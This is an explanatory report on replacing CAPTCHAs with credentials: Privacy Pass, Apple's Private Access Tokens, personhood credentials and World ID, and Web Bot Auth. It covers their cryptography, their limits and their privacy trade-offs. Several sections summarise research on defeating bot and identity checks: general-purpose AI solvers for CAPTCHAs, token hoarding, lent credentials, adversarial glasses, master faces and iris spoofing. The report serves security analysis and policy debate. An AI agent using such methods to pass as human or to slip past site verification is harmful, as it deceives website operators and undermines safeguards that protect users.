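Changing the puzzle worked well against solvers trained for one type, because the attacker had to start again. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), the paper on the Halligan solver, argues that general-purpose models weaken this defence. Halligan treats each puzzle as a search, turning the instructions into a goal and the picture into a set of possible moves. In tests inside services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, it solved 70.6 per cent of puzzles of kinds it had not seen before. To stop such solvers, a new puzzle therefore has to require something that general-purpose models cannot yet do, as the motion test did for the models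 in its study.

For a temporary test, the third premise becomes that attackers need longer to train a solver than the site needs to find, check and introduce another puzzle. None of these studies measured either period. The Mooney experiment comes closest, since its detectors still did poorly after extensive training, but it did not include a search for the best solver an attacker could build.

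## Credentials in place of puzzles

A website can check who vouches for a visitor instead of testing what the visitor can do. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか?* (2026) reports that Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, argues for this change. Browserbase expects developers to eventually automate any task that has a right answer, and thinks sites should ask whether they can trust a visitor rather than whether it is human. The company has a commercial interest in this view because its customers run agents. Still, credentials do avoid the race with solvers, because the visitor doesn't need an ability that programs lack. The site relies instead on the credential's issuer and on what the issuer checked.

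### Privacy Pass

A cookie can show that a visitor passed an earlier check, but it also lets the site track them. The Privacy Pass protocols convey the result of a check without revealing who passed it. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes two parties besides the visitor and the site. An attester checks something about the visitor, and an issuer signs tokens for visitors the attester approves.

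1. The site sends the visitor's browser a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. The browser gives the attester the evidence it requires, such as a solved CAPTCHA or proof of a genuine device.
3. If the attester is satisfied, the browser sends the issuer a "blinded" request, which hides the token.
4. The issuer signs the request and returns it.
5. The browser removes the blinding and sends the signed token to the site, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

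If the attester's check is a CAPTCHA, the token saves the visitor from solving another one, but it proves no more than the puzzle did.

The issuer can sign a token without seeing it because of a property of RSA, a widely used signature scheme. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by n. For a token m, the browser picks a random number r and sends m · rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives

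(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · r.

The browser divides by r to get the signature mᵈ, and the site checks that (mᵈ)ᵉ = m.

Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but a small example can use n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with a token of 5 and r = 2. The browser computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 7, the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer raises 7 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 28, which the browser halves to get 14. The site checks that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5, the token. The issuer sees only 7 and 28, and the site sees only 5 and 14. Other tokens could have produced the same 7 with a different r, so the issuer and the site cannot match the request to the token even if they compare records.

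Even with blinding, the site receives the visitor's internet address. If only one visitor requests a token between the site's challenge and the reply, the timing also identifies that visitor.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published the architecture in June 2024 as an informational document.

### Apple's Private Access Tokens

In 2022, Apple built a version of Privacy Pass into iOS 16 and macOS Ventura, with itself as the attester. According to *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* (Pauly, 2022), an Apple server uses certificates stored in the device's security chip to confirm that the device is genuine, and verifies that its Apple account is in good standing. The server can also limit how many tokens a device gets, in case the device belongs to an attacker's phone farm.

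According to Apple's *About Automatic Verification*, Apple never learns which site the visitor is using, the issuer learns only that the device passed, and the site receives only the token. If an issuer had only one customer, a request to that issuer would reveal the site, so Pauly says each issuer must serve at least hundreds of servers.

The feature is on by default. Tatoris and Guerreiro announced Cloudflare's support in *Private Access Tokens*. Their launch-day forecast, which came from a supplier and was not a measurement, was that the tokens would eliminate nearly all the CAPTCHAs Cloudflare showed to people with supported devices.

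They also describe the tokens as a way to validate that real users are visiting, but a token establishes only that a genuine device with a good account requested it. That is a reasonable sign of a person because such devices cost money. It does not establish that a person was using the device at the time, or how many devices that person owns.

### Personhood credentials and World ID

A site that limits each person to one vote or one account needs a way to count people rather than devices. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital token that shows an issuer once verified the holder as a person, without revealing which person. The issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder appears under a different pseudonym on each site, and neither the sites nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. The issuer could be a government or a private organisation,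 and need not use biometrics.

One way to make the pseudonyms is to keep a secret number s on the holder's phone and compute

pseudonym = H(s, site),

where H is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. A person who returns to the same forum gets the same pseudonym, so the forum can enforce a ban. A second forum sees an unrelated one. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic demonstration that s belongs to a valid credential, without disclosing s.

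The proposal relies on two current limits of AI systems, which can imitate a person online but cannot turn up at an office or forge signatures made with sound cryptography.

World ID is a deployed system of this kind. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, launched it publicly in July 2023. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes, and software converts the pattern of each iris into a string of bits. If no one already enrolled has a matching string, the person can register a credential stored on their phone. A site that accepts World ID receives a proof and a pseudonym rather than the iris pattern.

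### Learned models at enrolment

The cryptography protects the credential only after someone has decided that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. With face or iris enrolment, software makes much of that decision, and it can make the same kinds of errors as other image-recognition systems.

The check for duplicates gets harder as the system grows. If each comparison wrongly finds a match with probability f, and N people have already enrolled, the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer is

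1 − (1 − f)ᴺ,

assuming that the errors are independent. With 10 million people enrolled and an error rate of one in a million, the system would reject almost every newcomer. At one in a billion, it would reject about 1 per cent. A large system therefore has to demand a very close match, but this makes it easier for someone already enrolled to pass as new. A person who wants a second credential does not have to resemble anyone. They only have to make the software miss their earlier record.

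*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that a perturbation can work on a real face. The researchers computed patterns for spectacle frames, printed them and wore them in front of a camera. Across six attempts to impersonate a chosen person, the share of pictures that the face-recognition model labelled as that person ranged from 16 to 100 per cent. The frames also helped wearers avoid being recognised as themselves. The test was white-box and used models trained to recognise at most 143 people, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work at enrolment.

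In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf used a generative model to search for synthetic faces that each match many people. Fewer than ten of these faces together matched over 40 per cent of the people in a standard collection, on each of three recognition systems. Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested such faces on newer models and larger collections, and found that a face computed on one model did about as well on another as an ordinary stranger's photograph. Poor transfer between models therefore limits this attack, as it limits many others. Such faces also wouldn't help anyone get a second credential, because the duplicate check would reject them.

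The main concern with iris scans is whether the camera sees a living eye. Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020) ran a competition for software that detects fakes such as printed irises, patterned contact lenses and artificial eyes. The best entry wrongly rejected 0.46 per cent of genuine eyes but accepted 59.1 per cent of fakes, a weighted average over five types. The result is six years old and does not measure the Orb, which has its own sensors. It shows that a detector can accept almost every genuine eye and still miss most fakes, so an issuer that publishes only its error rate on genuine applicants reveals little about its security.

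### Web Bot Auth

An agent that identifies itself openly does not need to pass as a person. With Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, the agent signs its requests so that sites can recognise it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the procedure:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs parts of each request with a matching private key and includes the web address.
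3. The site fetches the keys, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. The site decides how to treat requests linked to that address. It might allow them, limit them or block them.

Sites already try to recognise bots by the name in their requests, which anyone can copy, or by their internet addresses, which may belong to a cloud provider with many customers. A signature is harder to fake. An operator can also change its keys without losing its reputation, because its web address stays the same.

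A valid signature proves only that someone with one of the published keys signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A blocked operator can set up a new address. A missing signature does not show whether a request came from a person or a bot, since most requests from both are unsigned. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, so it cannot replace a test meant to catch dishonest ones.

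The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter also excludes methods for distinguishing people from bots that do not take part. The charter set a deadline of April 2026 for the group to submit its main specifications for approval. Meunier and Major's draft was still a working document on 1 September. Public software for verifying signatures already exists, including an Apache module and a version for Cloudflare's servers.

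### Limits without names

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's operator, but ordinary Privacy Pass tokens are anonymous, so it is hard to ban a visitor who misbehaves. Cloudflare argues that anonymous credentials could let sites limit how often someone visits, or block a particular abuser, without learning who they are. Its *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) presents an open system of such credentials as the way to protect both users' privacy and websites.

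The standards are unfinished. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026) records that on 22 July 2026 the working group abandoned one candidate, a credential that a visitor could present a limited number of times. The group had not found an attractive version with post-quantum unlinkability, which would prevent a future quantum computer from linking a person's visits. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) proposes an alternative, but it was still an individual draft when last updated in February. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), also a draft, proposes a way for sites to admit and limit wanted bots without tying each request to a particular sender.

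Browser makers may not wait for a standard. TechSpot (2026) reported in June that Cloudflare was working with Chrome, Edge and Firefox on PACT, which would give sites a reusable, private signal about whether to welcome a visitor.

### A credential lent or sold

A genuine credential does not prove that its rightful holder is using it. An attacker can reuse a borrowed credential, whereas a paid CAPTCHA solver provides a few seconds of human help.

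Each Private Access Token works only once, but many people could collect tokens and pass them to one program. Davidson and colleagues call this a "hoarding attack". The attester can limit how many tokens each device gets, and the site can require a token made for its latest challenge, which rules out tokens collected earlier. Neither measure stops a person from fetching a token for the program when it needs one.

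Personhood credentials make it more expensive for a spammer to open many accounts on any one site. Suppose people lend their credentials for $5 each and a site allows one account per credential. A spammer would pay $5,000 for 1,000 accounts, while solving services charge at most about $5 for 1,000 puzzles. But the spammer could use each borrowed credential on 100 different sites, which would lower the price to 5 cents an account. The sites could not detect this by comparing pseudonyms, because the system prevents them from linking a user's visits across sites.

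In 2023, journalists reported that people were selling World IDs obtained with other people's irises. To limit such transfers, an issuer can make credentials expire or require a new face check before each use. But the face check adds another learned model, and someone willingly lending a credential can still look into the camera.

With Web Bot Auth, an operator that lends its signing key risks its own reputation, because sites will attribute the borrower's behaviour to the operator's web address. This gives honest operators a reason to guard their keys, but it matters little to someone with a new address, who has little reputation to lose.

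### An agent with its owner's permission

Suppose a woman asks an agent to book a medical appointment for her. If the agent operates Safari on her Mac, the system can send a Private Access Token automatically, because none of the checks Pauly describes establishes who is controlling the browser. If the same agent runs in a data centre without an Apple device, it gets no token, even though she gave it the same permission.

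Adler and colleagues suggest that a person who delegates a task to an agent could use a personhood credential to show that the agent acts for a real, accountable person, without giving their name. A clinic could then limit each person to one booking, however many agents they used. A site that needs a person to be present, such as one holding an online exam, would still have to check that separately.

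Web Bot Auth can identify an agent but cannot prove that it has permission to act for someone else. Meunier and Major give an example in which Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The site can verify that the browser forwarded a request the agent signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The protocol does not authenticate Alice.

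### A person without a supported device

People without a recent Apple device and an Apple account cannot use Private Access Tokens. Educated Guesswork's *Private Access Tokens, also not great* adds that Chrome and Firefox on a Mac cannot use them either, because those browsers have their own networking software. Pauly tells developers to treat the tokens as optional, so these visitors can still get in, though they may have to solve a CAPTCHA.

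An issuer could include people who cannot pass the device check by also accepting a solved CAPTCHA. But the token does not show the site which check a visitor passed, so Davidson and colleagues point out that it is no stronger as evidence than the easier check. An attacker would skip the device check and buy a solved puzzle for half a cent. Adding an alternative therefore weakens security unless it is about as hard to abuse as the device check.

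Personhood credentials need not depend on a particular brand of phone, and an issuer could let people enrol in person with documents instead of a scan. World ID's iris scan excludes people who cannot reach an Orb or whose eyes the device cannot read. Web Bot Auth does not help people who browse without an agent.

### An issuer that is hacked or refuses someone

If an issuer relies on several attesters and bots can fool one, a site cannot tell which tokens came through that attester, so it has to distrust all of the issuer's tokens until the issuer removes it. A stolen issuer key is worse, because the thief can sign tokens without any check. The issuer can replace the key, but honest visitors lose their unused tokens too.

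Unlike a key, a leaked iris pattern cannot be replaced. In 2024, World ID's developers began splitting each iris code into secret shares held by separate parties, so that no single party stores a usable copy. This reduces the danger from a single break-in, but people must still trust the parties not to combine their shares.

Web Bot Auth limits the damage from a stolen key to one operator. The operator removes the key from the list at its web address, and sites reject the key once they fetch the new list. Until then, the thief can pose as that operator.

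An honest person can also lose access because an issuer refuses them. Someone whose Apple account is no longer in good standing gets no tokens, and the site may not be able to tell whether the check failed or the browser ignored the challenge. Refusal could do more harm with a personhood credential, since a single mistaken iris match could exclude someone from every site that requires that issuer. Having several issuers would give people an alternative, but someone who enrolled with five could get five credentials. Web Bot Auth has no issuer to refuse anyone, because operators publish their own keys.

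### Privacy and power

These credentials arguably reveal less than the hidden checks they might replace. Tatoris and Guerreiro write that an ordinary CAPTCHA provider can see a visitor's internet address, device, behaviour and the site they are visiting, and link these to visits to other sites. Private Access Tokens divide much of this information between organisations that cannot easily combine it.

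The protection depends on how the organisations run the system. An issuer can mark people's tokens by signing them with different keys, and 33 yes-or-no marks would be enough to distinguish everyone on Earth. A site could also ask for tokens from ten issuers and sort visitors into as many as 1,024 groups by which ones they held. Davidson and colleagues recommend limits on such marks and on the number of issuers, but the architecture has no way to stop separate companies from colluding.

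Another objection to biometric enrolment is that people must hand over sensitive data before they receive any anonymity. Kenya suspended World ID enrolment in August 2023, and Spain's data protection authority ordered a temporary halt in March 2024. A credential based on an existing government document would avoid a biometric scan but would give the government power over who can take part online.

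Limiting the number of issuers protects privacy by keeping each group of indistinguishable visitors large, but it also concentrates power. Educated Guesswork argues that good privacy could make this worse, because people who might resist a requirement to log in with Google have less reason to object to an invisible token. As long as many people lack a supported device, a site that turns them away loses too many visitors. If Android and Windows adopted similar tokens, only a small minority would be left without one, and sites could give them endless puzzles or refuse to serve them.

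Some firms already have several roles. Cloudflare issues tokens and checks them for its customers, and its employees helped write the Privacy Pass architecture and the drafts for Web Bot Auth and Anonymous Credit Tokens. Its expertise helps get standards adopted, but its combined roles give it influence over both the rules and the websites that apply them. Davidson and colleagues suggest shared governance, or having many parties jointly carry out the attester's check. The Web Bot Auth charter includes a commitment to consider the openness of the web and to avoid bottlenecks. Neither document can require websites to keep an alternative means of access for people without a credential.
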